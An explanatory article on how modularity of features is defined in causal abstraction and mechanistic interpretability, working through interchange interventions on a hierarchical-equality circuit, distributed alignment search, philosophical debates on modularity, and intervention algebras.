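# Definitions of modularity for features in causal abstraction and interpretability

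## Causal models, interventions and features in neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour. A network turns an input into an output through layers of numerical units called neurons, and the values of a layer's neurons during one run make up that layer's hidden state. Researchers try to split this state into features that each carry one piece of information, such as whether two shapes match or whether a sum needs a carried one. In this setting, modularity is the requirement that each feature be a separate part of the network that a researcher can set without changing the others.

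Modularity matters because researchers test claims about a feature by changing the supposed feature in the middle of a run and observing the output. If the change also alters other features, the output may shift for reasons unrelated to the claim. Several precise definitions of a modular feature now exist, and they differ on which features count as modular. Their vocabulary comes largely from the theory of causal models, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) extended in *Causal Abstraction* to cover most of the field's methods.

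### A circuit as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of other variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a circuit for a task called hierarchical equality, which asks whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. Psychologists use versions of the task to test for abstract thought.

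The circuit has seven variables, each 0 or 1. The inputs are A1, A2, A3 and A4. B1 is 1 if A1 = A2, B2 is 1 if A3 = A4, and the output, C, is 1 if B1 = B2. Each of these three is 0 otherwise.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. For example, fixing B2 at 1 stops it from depending on A3 and A4 but doesn't change how C depends on B2. Giving the circuit an input is also a hard intervention on the four A variables.

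B1 could be held at any value, but interpretability researchers usually take the value from another run. An interchange intervention sets a variable, during a run on one input (the base), to the value it takes on another input (the source). For example, in the base (1,1,0,0), both pairs match, so B1, B2 and C are all 1. In the source (1,0,0,0), the first pair doesn't match, so B1 is 0. When the base is run again with B1 held at 0, B2 is still 1 because A3 and A4 have not changed, but C becomes 0 because B1 and B2 now differ.

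| Run | A1–A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,1,0,0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 1,0,0,0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base, with B1 from the source | 1,1,0,0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This result follows from arithmetic in the circuit, but for a network it is a prediction. If some part of the network does the job of B1, copying that part's state from the source run into the base run should flip the answer from yes to no.

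This pair of inputs is a rather weak test, though. The source's own output is 0, so copying over the entire hidden state would also give the predicted 0. The source (1,0,1,0) is a better choice. Both of its pairs mismatch, so its output is 1, the same as the base's, but moving B1 alone from it into the base should give 0. An experiment that moves too much or too little will instead give 1.

### A network as a causal model

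A neural network is a causal model. Each neuron is a variable, and its mechanism is a weighted sum of its inputs followed by a fixed non-linear function. Researchers can read and overwrite any variable, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

Geiger and colleagues build by hand a thirteen-neuron network that solves hierarchical equality. Its non-linear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Four input neurons X1 to X4 hold the four objects. The four neurons of the first hidden layer compute

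H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2), H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1), H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4), H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3).

If X1 = X2, then H1 and H2 are both 0; otherwise exactly one of them is positive. Write p for H1 + H2, the size of the difference within the first pair, and q for H3 + H4, the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer holds ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output neuron computes

Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

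An output of 0 means "same relation" and a positive output means "different". With one mismatched pair Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and in the other cases it is 0. (The paper prints the two 0.99 weights without their minus signs. With positive weights two mismatched pairs would give 1.98 and hence the wrong answer, and the corresponding formula in *Causal Abstraction* has the minus signs.)

We can repeat the interchange intervention on this network. All four first-layer neurons are 0 on the base (1,1,0,0). On the source (1,0,0,0), H1 is 1 and the other three are 0. Copying H1 and H2 from the source into the base run changes p to 1 and leaves q at 0. The output is then 0.01, which means "different", as the circuit predicts.

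Causal abstraction is the name for this kind of match. A simpler model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one if the two agree under corresponding interventions. Stating this exactly takes two translations: one, τ, from states of the network to states of the circuit, and another, ω, from interventions on the network to interventions on the circuit. The condition is that for every intervention i that ω covers,

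τ(Run(network under i)) = Run(circuit under ω(i)).

If the equation holds, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives what the circuit gives under the translated intervention. Feeding in an input counts as an intervention, so the equation covers ordinary runs too, but satisfying it requires much more than matching outputs on those runs.

In the handmade network, B1 corresponds to the neurons {H1, H2} and B2 to {H3, H4}, and the two groups share no neuron. When each variable of the simpler model has its own separate group of low-level variables and its own rule for reading a value from that group, the simpler model is a constructive abstraction of the detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, shows that any such correspondence can be broken into three operations. The first ignores the variables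 that have no counterpart (here the second hidden layer), the second merges each remaining group into a single variable, and the third merges values, so that every way for the first pair to differ becomes "B1 = 0".

In this network, the rule reads B1 as 1 when H1 equals H2. Suppose a researcher forces both neurons to 5, a state that no input produces. The rule gives B1 = 1, but p is now 10. If the second pair matches, the network outputs 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means "different", while the circuit would output "same". The definition handles this by letting such rules be partial, meaning undefined on some states. The example also shows the appeal of interchange interventions, which only put a part of the network into a state that some real input produces.

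### When neurons are the wrong units

Trained networks rarely look like the handmade one. Geiger and colleagues recount that researchers who trained a network on hierarchical equality found no groups of neurons that would serve as B1 and B2. The usual cause is polysemantic neurons, each of which helps represent several concepts at once. Connectionist researchers described such overlapping codes in the 1980s, and interpretability researchers have since found them repeatedly.

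A small case shows what goes wrong. Geiger and colleagues tilt the two inputs of an AND gate by 20 degrees before storing them in two neurons. Do the same to B1 and B2. Two neurons, U and V, now hold

U = 0.94·B1 + 0.34·B2 and V = −0.34·B1 + 0.94·B2,

and the rest of the network undoes the tilt before comparing. No information is lost. But on the base (1,1,0,0), where B1 = B2 = 1, the neurons hold 1.28 and 0.60, and on the source (1,0,0,0), where B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, they hold 0.34 and 0.94. Copy U alone from the source into the base and undo the tilt: the later layers receive 0.12 for B1 and 0.68 for B2. The aim was to set B1 to 0 and leave B2 at 1. Copying V alone goes wrong as well, with 0.88 and 1.32. Each neuron carries some of both variables, so no intervention on one neuron can move one variable.

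The remedy is to change coordinates before intervening. Rotating the pair (U, V) back by 20 degrees makes the first new coordinate exactly B1 and the second exactly B2. An invertible function that re-expresses a hidden state in new coordinates is called an alignment map. (*Causal Abstraction* calls the general form a bijective translation, and other papers call it a featurizer.) Because the map is invertible, the original neuron values can always be recovered. An interchange intervention on a feature then takes four steps: apply the map to the hidden states from the base run and the source run, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, apply the inverse map, and run the rest of the network on the result. In the tilted example, this sets U to 0.34 and V to 0.94, so the later layers receive the correct values, B1 = 0 and B2 = 1.

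A feature in this sense is one or more coordinates of the mapped state. It need not correspond to any particular neuron. In the tilted example, setting B1 means changing both neurons together. For the network trained on hierarchical equality, rotating one layer's hidden state was enough to make the circuit a constructive abstraction of the network, with groups of rotated coordinates in place of the handmade network's groups of neurons.

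### Finding the map and scoring it

In practice, the researcher does not know the angle of the tilt, and a real hidden state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the map by training. The researcher picks a hidden layer, a variable such as B1, and a number of dimensions. DAS starts from random directions at right angles to one another, performs interchange interventions along them, and compares the network's outputs with those the circuit predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed.

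The standard score for the result is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (interchange interventions after which the network gives the predicted output) ÷ (all interchange interventions tried).

If base and source are always the same input, this measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. With different inputs it is stricter, because the right answer after an intervention can be one that neither input would produce. A post by Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers and is hypothesized to add the first two before adding the third. The inputs (1,3,5) and (4,5,6) sum to 9 and 15. If the partial sum 4 + 5 = 9 from the second input replaces the partial sum in the run on the first, the network should output 9 + 5 = 14. A network can add perfectly and still fail this test if it never computes the partial sum or does not use it.

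IIA has no fixed baseline. The hierarchical equality circuit has 16 possible inputs and so 256 pairs of base and source. In half of those pairs, base and source agree on B1, so the predicted output is the base's own. A neuron with no effect on the output would therefore score 50 per cent as a candidate for B1, and copying over the whole hidden state would score the same. How informative an IIA score is depends on which pairs are tested, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) warn in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that careless sampling can leave out the pairs that matter most.

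Their results on language models give an idea of the scores reached in practice. For two-digit addition, they hypothesised a variable that records whether to carry a one. In the base input "17+25", the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. Replacing that carry with the one from "30+47", which is 0, should change the answer to 32. With DAS, the carry variable reached an IIA of 65 per cent in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and 54 per cent on average over layers. For multiple-choice grade-school science questions, the hypothesised variable was the position of the right answer in the list, and DAS reached 84 per cent in the best layer and 74 per cent on average. DAS was the best method overall, but for the carry variable in Google's Gemma-2 2B it reached only 35 per cent in the best layer, compared with 43 per cent for a method that simply selected ordinary neurons.

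A low score like that is hard to interpret. Gemma-2 may add without a carry variable of the hypothesised kind, or it may have one that the search missed, perhaps because it covered the wrong maps. DAS usually searches only over rotations. Allowing more kinds of maps could help it find a variable that rotations miss, but a high score becomes harder to interpret as the maps become more flexible. A second small circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows why.

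### What makes a feature a separate part

This second circuit solves hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. Like B1, D1 encodes whether the first pair matches. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output C copies D2. The circuit answers every input correctly, but no later variable depends on D1. An interchange intervention on D1 therefore never changes C, so D1 scores 50 per cent as a candidate for B1.

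We now allow an alignment map whose first coordinate is D1 and whose second records whether D1 equals D2. The map is invertible, and on every ordinary run its coordinates equal B1 and B2. For example, the base (1,1,0,0) has coordinates (1,1). Replacing the first coordinate with its value from the source (1,0,0,0) gives (0,1), which the inverse map converts to D1 = 0 and D2 = 0. C then becomes 0, as the original circuit predicts. Interchange interventions on these coordinates match the circuit's predictions for all 256 pairs, so the IIA is 100 per cent.

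It is debatable whether this circuit "really" contains B2. Every intervention has the right effect, which is enough for someone who only wants to control the output. But the original circuit's last step compares B1 with B2, and nothing in the second circuit does that on an ordinary run. Instead, the inverse map makes the comparison each time the researcher intervenes. Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to say that the second circuit implements the first, though they grant that this claim may explain little.

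A stricter rule would exclude this case, but it could also exclude features we want to keep. If only neurons count as features, the second circuit no longer contains B2, but neither does the trained network in which a simple rotation uncovered it. Allowing only linear maps would fit the linear representation hypothesis (the claim that networks encode concepts in directions or linear subspaces of their hidden states). This rule permits the rotation and excludes the map from D1 and D2, because no weighted sum of two bits computes whether they are equal. Geiger and colleagues think even this rule is too restrictive, and cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a non-linear form. They prefer to allow any invertible map whose features can be set independently, a condition they make exact with what they call an intervention algebra, and to leave the rest to experiment.

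A definition of modular features is too strict if it excludes features that networks use. A permissive definition admits many candidates. At the extreme, an empty definition admits every candidate in every network, so we learn nothing about a network by finding a modular feature in it. Beyond producing the right outputs under intervention, what must be true of a set of features for each to count as a separate part?

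## Modularity as mechanisms that can be changed one at a time

The oldest version of this idea comes from economics. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo called a measured economic relation autonomous to the extent that it would still hold if something else in the economy changed. He gave the example of a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road can yield an accurate formula for the car's top speed at each position of the accelerator pedal, and a driver can rely on it. But the formula may fail if any working part of the car changes, while the physical laws that govern the parts will still hold.

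The hierarchical equality circuit shows the same difference. Its mechanism for C compares B1 with B2. We can also derive a formula that computes C directly from the four inputs, and it is just as accurate on ordinary runs. But when we hold B1 at 0 on the input (1,1,0,0), the formula gives the wrong output, while the mechanism still gives the right one.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl included autonomy in his definition of a causal model. Each equation describes a separate mechanism, and an intervention can replace one mechanism without changing the others. Pearl wants to infer causes from statistical patterns. Evans and Shrapnel explain in *The Two Sides of Interventionist Causation* that he justifies this by assuming that such local interventions are possible and that the unmeasured influences on different variables are uncorrelated.

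Hausman and Woodward (1999) made the idea an explicit requirement in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*. As Evans and Shrapnel state it, a set of equations is modular if intervening on a variable X does not change the functional relation between an effect Y and any of Y's causes that lie off the path from X to Y. More simply, setting one variable leaves the other variables' equations unchanged.

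This definition depends on what "intervention" means. Woodward later gave four conditions an action must meet to count as an intervention on X when testing whether X causes Y. The action must cause X and cut X off from its usual causes. It may affect Y only through X, and it must be statistically independent of any cause of Y that works by another route. Giving a patient a pill fails the third condition if being treated also raises the patient's hopes and hope speeds recovery. Philosophers call such an action fat-handed. Copying the single neuron U in the tilted network was also fat-handed, because it changed both B1 and B2.

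### The argument for the causal Markov condition

Hausman and Woodward defined modularity as part of an argument for the causal Markov condition, which many methods for inferring causes from data depend on. Under this condition, once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, the variable is statistically independent of everything except its own effects. They argued that anyone who thinks of causes as a means of manipulating their effects has already accepted the condition.

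A barometer example gives the rough argument from modularity to the causal Markov condition. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the weather. If the reading still varies across days with the same pressure, the variation must come from something peculiar to the barometer, such as a sticky needle. The needle changes the reading and could affect the weather only through it, so it acts like an intervention on the reading. Because the reading does not cause the weather, modularity implies that the needle does not affect the weather either. On days of equal pressure, the reading therefore carries no information about the weather, as the causal Markov condition requires.

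The philosopher Nancy Cartwright published a critical commentary in 2002. Hausman and Woodward replied in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), where they granted that she had exposed gaps in the argument and set out to reconstruct it. In a companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they gave more weight to a different expectation, that causally unconnected variables do not vary together spontaneously.

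Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, called Hausman and Woodward's proof invalid. She added that its premise, that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test, does not concern manipulation. Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, also found the argument invalid, and its conclusion weaker than the causal Markov condition it was meant to establish. He traced the invalidity to two features of how Hausman and Woodward state modularity.

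One problem is that it concerns only pairs of variables, and variables can be independent in pairs but dependent as a group. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a light turns on when they match, any two of the three results are independent, but any two determine the third. The other problem is that it assumes interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes. A sticky barometer needle doesn't do that, because the barometer still responds to the pressure. Steel thinks a reformulated modularity would make the argument valid but doubts that it would then provide much new insight.

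Whether this proof holds doesn't matter much for neural networks, since researchers can intervene on a network directly and don't have to infer its causes from statistics. Cartwright's other objection matters more, because there she denies that a causal system has to be modular.

### Cartwright's toaster

In a commentary reprinted as *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (Cartwright, 2007), Cartwright agrees with Hausman and Woodward that an equation is a causal law if it stays true under interventions on its independent variables. She argues against the claim that our concept of causal law implies that each separate effect must be independently manipulable.

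Cartwright gives a counterexample in *Modularity* (Cartwright, 2001). Inside a toaster, heat expands a sensor until it touches a trip plate. This completes a circuit, a solenoid attracts a catch, and the catch releases a lever. The lever pushes the toast rack open and breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so it moves exactly as the lever moves. Cartwright asks which cause affects the rack and nothing else. If there is none, the toaster is a causal system in which one of the effects cannot be changed separately.

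She also considers a bomb that nobody can defuse and a device sealed in a vacuum so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing all of them. If causation required modularity, either nobody could build these devices or what happened inside them would not be causation. Neither conclusion seems right to her. Perhaps nobody can build such a bomb, but the reason would be nothing like the reason nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

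According to Cartwright, Hausman replies that we usually name only part of a cause. The complete cause of the rack's movement includes the bolt and the absence of anything in the rack's way, and the break in the circuit depends on neither. So the rack's movement has a cause of its own. If the bolt is loosened, the lever will still break the circuit but will not move the rack.

Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes the device this kind of toaster. Laws about levers and racks hold only for toasters of a certain design, and that design includes the bolt. Even if we count the bolt as a cause, every toaster built to the design has a tight bolt, so there is no variation to learn from. Some toasters from the same factory will have loose bolts, but they may well have other faults too. Obstructions are no better as a way to vary the effect, because they often destroy the relation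 between cause and effect, and we need something that moves the effect through its whole range.

Cartwright also reports Pearl's defence that counterfactual claims would be ambiguous without modularity. If someone asks what would have happened had the rack not moved, we need to know what to hold fixed. She responds that any rule that always gives a definite answer would remove the ambiguity. Pearl's rule is useful for modular systems, but that doesn't show that all systems are modular.

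Cartwright distinguishes two meanings of "modular". One is that every effect has a cause of its own within the working system, which her main argument denies. The other, which is all Pearl needs, is that another system is possible with the same laws except for the one that governs the chosen effect. Cartwright sees no reason why such a system must always be possible either, but the toaster isn't a counterexample, since a toaster with a loose bolt can exist. Some philosophers go further and make modularity a requirement for a correct model. On Gallow's account in *A Theory of Structural Determination*, a correct structural equations model is guaranteed to be modular.

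Interpretability researchers use "modularity" in Pearl's sense. A hard intervention on a neuron is like loosening a bolt, because it cuts the neuron off from its inputs, which never happens when the network runs normally. Researchers who object that such interventions put a network into artificial states in effect side with Cartwright, since they doubt that the altered network is still the one they wanted to explain.

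### Mechanisms that carry no information about one another

In machine learning, Bernhard Schölkopf, Dominik Janzing, Jonas Peters and others have developed a different idea of separateness, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the mechanism that produces one variable contains no information about the mechanisms that produce the others, though the variables themselves can be strongly correlated.

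*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Mejia, 2022) explains the principle with a ball track. A child places a ball somewhere on a slope, and two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. The starting position is the cause and the speed is the effect. A single action can change either the distribution of starting positions or the way measured speed depends on position, without changing the other. An older child will tend to start the ball higher, which changes only the distribution. Moving the light barriers changes only how the measured speed depends on position.

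The reverse direction is different, as a made-up example shows. A child starts the ball high half the time, and the ball arrives fast in 90 per cent of high starts and 10 per cent of low ones. Half of all runs are then fast, and 90 per cent of the fast runs started high. If an older child starts the ball high 80 per cent of the time, both figures change, to 74 per cent and 97 per cent.

Suppose instead that we want 74 per cent of runs to be fast while high starts still make up 90 per cent of fast runs and 10 per cent of slow ones. The child would have to start high in 69 per cent of runs, and someone would have to adjust the barriers so that 96 per cent of high starts and 24 per cent of low starts count as fast. Janzing and Mejia take the need to tune these two changes to each other as the sign that speed is not the cause of position.

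To make "no information" exact, write K(x) for the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. The information that two descriptions x and y share is then

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

where K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. If x and y have nothing in common, printing both takes about as much program as printing each separately, and I is close to 0. If they have a common part, the joint program can store it once, and I is roughly the length of that part. The principle says that I is close to 0, up to a small constant, when x and y describe different mechanisms of a causal system.

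This measure can favor some variables in a neural network over others. Suppose the angle in the tilted network is an arbitrary number with many digits instead of 20 degrees. The weights that compute U and V contain the angle's sine and cosine, and so do the weights of the next layer, which has to undo the tilt. A program that prints both layers needs to store the angle only once, so their mechanisms share information. Rotating the coordinates back removes the angle from both. By this measure, B1 and B2 are better variables than the neurons U and V, and we can tell this from the weights without running interventions to see whether the outputs match.

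But nobody can compute K in general, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether mechanisms change separately from one dataset to another. It is also unclear why a trained network should satisfy the principle in any coordinates. The slope of a track and the habits of a child may be determined separately, but gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce one error, and later layers can adapt to any peculiarity of the earlier ones.

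### Starting from the actions

Woodward defines an intervention in terms of causes. To know that an action intervenes on X alone, we need to know that it doesn't affect Y by another route, which is already a causal claim. Janzing and Mejia picture a closed box with several voltage dials and a knob under each. If we can open the box and follow the wires, we may find that the third knob changes only the third voltage. If we can't, we see only which dials move when we turn the knob, and to interpret that pattern we need the causal structure we were trying to find.

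Their solution is to take a set of elementary actions as given and define causation from it. For two variables, X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or preserves X and changes that relation. With more variables, a causal graph is valid if the actions fall into classes, one for each variable, and the actions in a class change only that variable's mechanism. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) point out in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that no class may be empty, so every variable needs at least one action of its own.

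For example, suppose an urn holds five blue balls and five red ones, and a player may only swap a ball for one of the other color or add or remove a red ball. Swapping a red ball for a blue one raises the number of blue balls to six but preserves the rule that the number of red balls equals ten minus the number of blue ones. Adding a red ball to the original urn leaves five blue balls but changes the ten in the rule to eleven. By the definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red ones. Adding a blue ball without changing the number of red ones takes two moves, adding a red ball and then swapping it for a blue one.

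Janzing and Mejia acknowledge that this result is odd. A swap treats the two colours alike, and it counts as an intervention on blue only because of what the other moves are. If players could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the arrow would point the other way. But the arrow is more than a label, because LiNGAM, a standard statistical method for discovering causes, infers the same direction from the counts if independent coin flips decide which moves to make.

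With many colours in a chain, each move swaps a ball for one of a neighbouring colour. All the arrows point one way if the player may add balls of the first colour, and the opposite way if the player may add balls of the last. So a change at one end of the chain reverses the mechanisms everywhere else. Janzing and Mejia admit that this contradicts the spirit of modularity, according to which each mechanism is an independent part of nature, but they accept it for abstract variables of this sort.

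They also accept that the arrows may disagree with the physical order of events. Persuading smokers not to buy from a cigarette machine lowers both the number of packets it sells in a day and the money it takes, while a small change in price alters only the money. By the definition, sales therefore cause takings, even though each customer's money goes in before the packet comes out.

The actions also matter when variables are averages. Suppose that X1 sets Y1 and Y2 sets X2, but we observe only X, the average of X1 and X2, and Y, the average of Y1 and Y2. If we raise X through X1, Y rises too, and we conclude that X causes Y. If we raise Y through Y2, we conclude the opposite. A feature of a network is often a similar summary of many neurons, and two ways of setting it to the same value can have different effects. In the handmade network, for example, forcing both H1 and H2 to 5 produced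 a state that still read as "match" but made the output wrong.

The weak point of the definition is the word "elementary". Janzing and Mejia think it is obvious which actions are simpler in cases like the ball track, and they suggest that physics may help measure an action's complexity, but they leave the general question open. Their definition replaces the question of what counts as an intervention on X with the question of which actions to start from. That may still be progress, because people can often list what they can do to a system before they know its causal structure.

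### Why every network passes

One line of code can overwrite a neuron, and every later neuron still applies its usual weights to its inputs. Nothing in the network corresponds to Cartwright's bolt. Any network therefore satisfies Hausman and Woodward's definition when its neurons are the variables, even an untrained network with random weights. The definition is harder to satisfy in economics, because an economist can be wrong about which equations will still hold after a new tax. This mistake isn't possible with a network's neurons, because the program that runs the network specifies their equations.

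Modularity can distinguish one network from another, or a real feature from a spurious one, only through the choice of variables and actions. Some sets of variables cannot be changed one at a time. Janzing and Mejia give the example of the hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which must add up to 24, so changing one means changing at least one other. Three weighted sums of two neurons have the same problem, since any two of them normally determine the third.

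But this excludes very little. Any alignment map produces coordinates that a researcher can set one at a time. The operation on the original network that sets a coordinate differs from map to map, and it can be complicated. Geiger and colleagues work out how to hold B1 at 0 in the circuit with D1 and D2. D1 becomes a constant 0, and D2 gets a new mechanism that depends only on A3 and A4 and gives 1 when they differ. (The paper prints the constant as 1, which must be a slip, because the map gives B1 the same value as D1.) This operation changes two mechanisms if the variables are D1 and D2, so it is not an intervention on D1 alone, but it changes only one if the variables are B1 and B2. Under this definition, then, whether the operation is modular depends on which variables we choose.

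We could try to begin with elementary actions, as Janzing and Mejia do. With an urn, the rules of the game limit what a player can do. But a computer can make almost any change to a hidden state, and rotating forty neurons is hardly harder than overwriting one, so we can't identify the elementary actions by how easy they are to carry out.

Changes to the input are a more natural choice, because they put the network only into states that it reaches by itself. Suppose the elementary actions on the tilted network are changing whether the first pair matches and changing whether the second pair matches. Each action changes both U and V, so no action changes one neuron without changing the other, and no causal graph over the two neurons is valid. B1 and B2 pass, since each action changes exactly one of them. This is the result we wanted, and it doesn't depend on treating rotations as special.

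The same actions are less helpful in the other circuit. A change to the first pair flips D1 and D2 together and preserves the relation between them, while a change to the second pair flips D2 alone. D1 and D2 therefore count as variables under the definition, with an arrow from D1 to D2, even though D2's mechanism doesn't take D1 as input. B1 and B2 also count as variables, with no arrow between them. Changes to the input can show which variables respond separately to the world, but not which variables the rest of the network uses.

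Geiger and colleagues therefore constrain the set of actions but not the individual actions. An action may be any interventional, which is an operation that turns a model's old mechanisms into new ones, however many it replaces. The actions must combine with one another according to the same laws as hard interventions.

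## Modular features defined by the algebra of interventions

Computer memory follows the same laws. When a program writes to two different addresses, the order of the writes doesn't affect what the memory holds afterwards. When it writes to the same address twice, only the later value remains. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues base their definition of a modular feature on this pattern.

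### Operations that change mechanisms

A small model shows which operations they allow. It has two variables, X and Y. X is a digit from 0 to 9, and it is 0 unless someone intervenes. Y is true if X is greater than 5 and false otherwise.

A hard intervention could hold Y at true. A soft intervention replaces Y's mechanism with another function, which need not be constant, such as one that makes Y true if X is at most 5. An interventional computes the new mechanism from the old one, for example by taking whatever mechanism Y has and negating its output.

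In this model, reversing Y's mechanism once has the same effect as the soft intervention, since both make Y true if X is at most 5. But applying the soft intervention again changes nothing further, while reversing the mechanism again restores the original model.

Every hard intervention is a soft intervention, and every soft intervention is an interventional that ignores the old mechanism. An interventional can change several mechanisms together and use all the old ones to compute each new one. Intervening on features spread over several neurons requires this generality. In the tilted network, the neuron U carries part of B1 and part of B2. Setting only B1 requires changing U's mechanism while keeping B2's contribution to it, whereas hard and soft interventions discard the old mechanism.

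However, interventionals include every way to turn one model into another with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues give an example that reverses Y's mechanism and makes X depend on Y, so that X is 6 if Y is true and 0 if Y is false. Under the reversed mechanism, Y is false when X is 6 and true when X is 0, so no pair of values satisfies both mechanisms and the new model has no solution. Applying the same interventional again gives a model with two solutions. It would be strange to describe this as setting one separate part of the model, so the definition has to pick out better-behaved sets of interventionals.

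### The two laws

Write x ∘ y for performing x and then y. Hard interventions on single variables obey two laws:

- If x and y set different variables, x ∘ y = y ∘ x.
- If x and y set the same variable, x ∘ y = y.

The law about different variables is usually called commutativity. Geiger and colleagues call the other law left-annihilativity, because the operation on the left has no effect on the result. The equals sign means that both sides change any given model in the same way, which is a stronger claim than agreement on one input. In the equality circuit, for instance, we can hold B1 at 0 and B2 at 1 in either order, and holding B1 at 0 and then at 1 is the same as holding it at 1.

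Reversing a mechanism breaks the law about setting the same variable, under which repeating an operation should have no further effect. If a variable is 0 or 1 and an operation replaces its mechanism F with 1 − F, applying it twice gives back F, but the law requires 1 − F. Adding a fixed amount also breaks the law, since adding 2 twice adds 4. Researchers often steer language models by adding a fixed vector to a hidden state, which by this standard shifts a feature rather than setting it. Replacing the state's coordinate along the vector's direction with a chosen value would obey the law.

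Geiger and colleagues also give an example in which the parts are smaller than a variable. Suppose a variable holds a whole number, and an operation replaces one digit of the number its mechanism computes. To set the digit in position p to q, where p is 0 for units and 1 for tens, the operation subtracts the old digit times 10^p and adds q times 10^p. If the mechanism gives 472, setting the tens digit to 9 gives 492, and then setting the units digit to 5 gives 495. Setting the units digit first gives 475, and then setting the tens digit gives 495 again. Setting the tens digit to 9 and then to 3 leaves it at 3.

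These operations therefore combine exactly as if each digit were a separate variable. A hard intervention on the original variable cannot set one digit and leave the others unchanged, because it overwrites all the digits at once.

### Variables built from operations

So far we have relied on knowing which variable each operation sets, but the formal definition doesn't require this. A set of operations is an intervention algebra if the operations can be matched one to one with the hard interventions on some collection of variables, so that combining two operations matches combining the corresponding hard interventions. The variables do not have to be those of the original model. In the digit example, setting the tens digit to 9 matches holding a new variable, the tens digit, at 9.

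To compare long sequences of operations, Geiger and colleagues reduce each one to a normal form in two steps. Take the sequence

B1 = 0, B2 = 1, C = 0, B1 = 1.

The first step removes every item that a later item overwrites, which leaves B2 = 1, C = 0, B1 = 1. The second step sorts the remaining items by a fixed order of variables, giving B1 = 1, B2 = 1, C = 0. They prove that the two laws make two sequences equal exactly when the sequences have the same normal form.

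The representation theorem starts from a set of labels sorted into groups, without any causal model. Labels in the same group are treated as setting the same thing, and labels in different groups as setting different things. Two finite sequences of labels count as the same if the laws then make them equal. The theorem states that all finite sequences of labels, compared in this way, always form an intervention algebra.

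The proof constructs a variable from each group of labels, with the labels as its possible values. A sequence of labels then corresponds to the hard intervention we get by carrying out its items in order. Two sequences correspond to the same hard intervention exactly when they are equal under the laws, because equal sequences have the same normal form, while the normal forms of unequal sequences differ on at least one variable.

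In this construction, a variable is just a group of operations that overwrite one another and don't interfere with operations in other groups. Janzing and Mejia also start from actions, but they need to know which actions are elementary, whereas Geiger and colleagues need to know only how the actions combine. The drawback is that the proof places no condition on what a variable means or on whether a network computes it.

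A related theorem covers soft interventions on single variables. These also obey both laws, because a replacement that doesn't depend on the old mechanism doesn't depend on any earlier replacement either. The values of the new variables are then functions, so setting one of these variables means choosing a mechanism.

The algebra also defines an order on interventions, in which one intervention is included in another if performing it after the other changes nothing. For example, holding B1 at 0 is included in holding B1 at 0 and B2 at 1. When Geiger and colleagues match interventions on a detailed model with interventions on a simpler one, they require the match to preserve this order. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) restates the two laws as a way to decide which intervention prevails when two affect the same variable, but it uses an older definition that requires only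 an order on each model's interventions and a match that preserves it. An order may well be enough to compare two models whose variables are already given, but the laws matter more for deciding what can count as a variable.

### Recoding a network's state

The other half of the definition is the bijective translation, an invertible function τ from the states of a model to the states of a new set of variables. It is the general form of an alignment map.

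The translation also determines the new variables' mechanisms. If F stands for all the old mechanisms together, the new mechanisms are

F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*))).

We convert values v* of the new variables into values of the old variables, apply the old mechanisms, and convert the result back. Each new variable's mechanism is the corresponding coordinate of the converted result.

The tilted AND gate shows the effect on later mechanisms. It outputs 1 when 1.28 times one neuron plus 0.60 times the other equals 2. After we rotate the coordinates back by 20 degrees, it outputs 1 when the two new coordinates sum to 2. The gate computes the same function, but the formula now looks like a test for two 1s.

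Every hard intervention on the new variables has a counterpart among the interventionals on the old model. To hold some new coordinates at chosen values, the operation replaces the old mechanisms F with

v ↦ τ⁻¹(τ(F(v)) with the chosen coordinates overwritten).

In the short talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) described this procedure only for rotations. The 2025 definition allows any invertible function.

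A translation keeps all the detail of the original model, so each hard intervention on the new variables has exactly one such counterpart. In causal abstraction generally, by contrast, many low-level interventions can typically achieve the same high-level one, as Lorenz and Tull (2026) note in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, which restates the theory in the language of category theory.

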